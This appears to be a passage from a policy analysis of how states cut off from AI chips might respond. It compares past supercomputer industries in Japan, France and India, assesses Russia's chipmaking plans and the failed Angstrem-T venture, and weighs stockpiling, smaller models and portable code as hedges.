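Japan built a strong computer industry without being refused computers. Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC could buy American technology and sell abroad, and by the mid-1980s their supercomputers rivalled Cray's. Japan's government and large electronics companies had supported the industry for years.

France developed a competitive supercomputer industry only decades after the ban on the 6600. The CEA credits this to its programme for simulating nuclear weapons, which became more important after France ended nuclear tests in 1996. The programme gave French manufacturers a demanding customer for many years, at a time when France could also buy American machines. Steady orders may therefore do more than a ban to build a domestic industry.

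Choosing only famous cases also makes success look more common than it is, because later writers say less about countries that spend money on a chip factory and get no useful chips. France, India and China all had nuclear programmes, large state budgets and many trained engineers before the refusals.

### Russia's attempt to make chips

India's method would be much harder to repeat with AI chips. C-DAC could link ordinary imported processors, which were becoming so common that governments had trouble controlling them. The American government's audit office cites a Stanford study that found controls below a certain level of computer performance would become increasingly ineffective (GAO 1998). Advanced accelerators are scarcer because few factories can make either the processors or their memory. A state refused by both Washington and Beijing could not buy the parts it would need to build a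 substitute.

Russia would then have to make chips itself. Engineers describe manufacturing processes in nanometres, and smaller numbers usually mean more transistors in the same area. Russia's main chipmaker, Mikron, works mostly at 90 nanometres and above. A government plan presented in October 2023 called for production at 65 nanometres in 2026, 28 in 2027 and 14 in 2030. China's SMIC began mass production at 14 nanometres in 2019, so Russia would reach that level 11 years after SMIC even if it met its 2030 target.

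Russia's manufacturing tools are further behind than those targets suggest. Russian and Belarusian engineers recently completed a lithography machine for 350-nanometre chips, and their next machine was due to reach 130 nanometres in 2026. Making 28-nanometre chips requires far better machines. Sberbank's proposed microelectronics corporation could pool money and staff, but it would still have to find the machines. China could sell Russia some of this equipment, but Russia would then depend on China for its factories as well as its chips.

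An AI chip made with a 28-nanometre process would be useful but weak. Google's first AI accelerator, which it began using in 2015, used that process and performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second. About 11 of them would match one Ascend 950DT in arithmetic speed, but nearly 120 would be needed to match its memory bandwidth. Better memory would narrow the bandwidth gap, but Russia does not make advanced memory. Google also built the chip only to run models, not to train them.

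Russia has tried to catch up in chipmaking before. In 2008 a state bank agreed to lend more than €800 million to Angstrem-T, which bought a used chip production line from the American company AMD. The equipment spent years in storage, production started very late, and the company went bankrupt in 2019. Angstrem-T had bought its main equipment before the sanctions of 2014, so foreign refusal explains only part of its failure.

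### Cheaper ways to prepare for a cutoff

A partner can reduce China's leverage without making its own chips. The table uses the earlier example of a state that has 10,000 Ascend 950DTs and loses 10% of its chips each year. The 10,000 chips are worth $200 million at Epoch AI's assumed price. The costs in the table are rough illustrations.

| Response | Cost | Time needed | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
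| Buy 3,000 spare chips | $60 million | As long as Huawei takes to deliver | The cluster's present size for three years |
| Use smaller models | Mostly staff time | Weeks or months | The number of users the cluster can serve |
| Make programs portable | About $1.5 million | Nine months | The ability to use another maker's chips |
| Build a 28-nanometre factory | Several billion dollars | Many years | A supply of much weaker chips |

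Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory kept it supplied for a while after American controls took effect. A partner could likewise stockpile chips and spare parts, but it would have to buy them before a dispute began, and Huawei has few extra to sell. If the partner ordered 30% more chips than its data centre could hold, Beijing might also suspect that it expected a dispute.

Spare chips keep the cluster running but do not help it grow. To add 5,000 chips a year through a three-year cutoff, the partner would need to store another 15,000. By the end of the cutoff, much of that stock would look like poor value next to newer chips.

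A partner can do more with the chips it has by running smaller models. If failures had cut its 10,000 chips to 7,290 after three years and memory were the main limit, it could run as many copies as before by using a model 27% smaller. Users would probably get worse answers on hard tasks but might notice little difference in translation or document searches. A partner can test this before a cutoff by running a smaller model alongside its main one.

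Portable programs make it easier for a partner state to use whatever chips it can find. When India's C-DAC replaced its British processors with Intel's, it kept the same programming tools, so users could move their work to the new machine without much trouble. It then designed its next PARAM supercomputer to accept processors from different makers. India still imported every processor, but it was less dependent on any one company.

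Writing programs that run on different chips is harder for AI because so much existing work relies on Nvidia's software, which the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution (2026) considers costly to leave. A program that avoids features specific to one chip may also run more slowly. A government could limit the slowdown by writing a few critical parts separately for Huawei and Nvidia chips and using the same code for the rest.

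Portable code is of little use to a state that can't get other chips. It would help Malaysia more than Russia, and Russia more than a state with no access to the grey market. Spare chips and smaller models offer more protection to a state with nowhere else to buy. They could keep a government's existing AI services running through a dispute, but could not provide the larger computing clusters it had planned.
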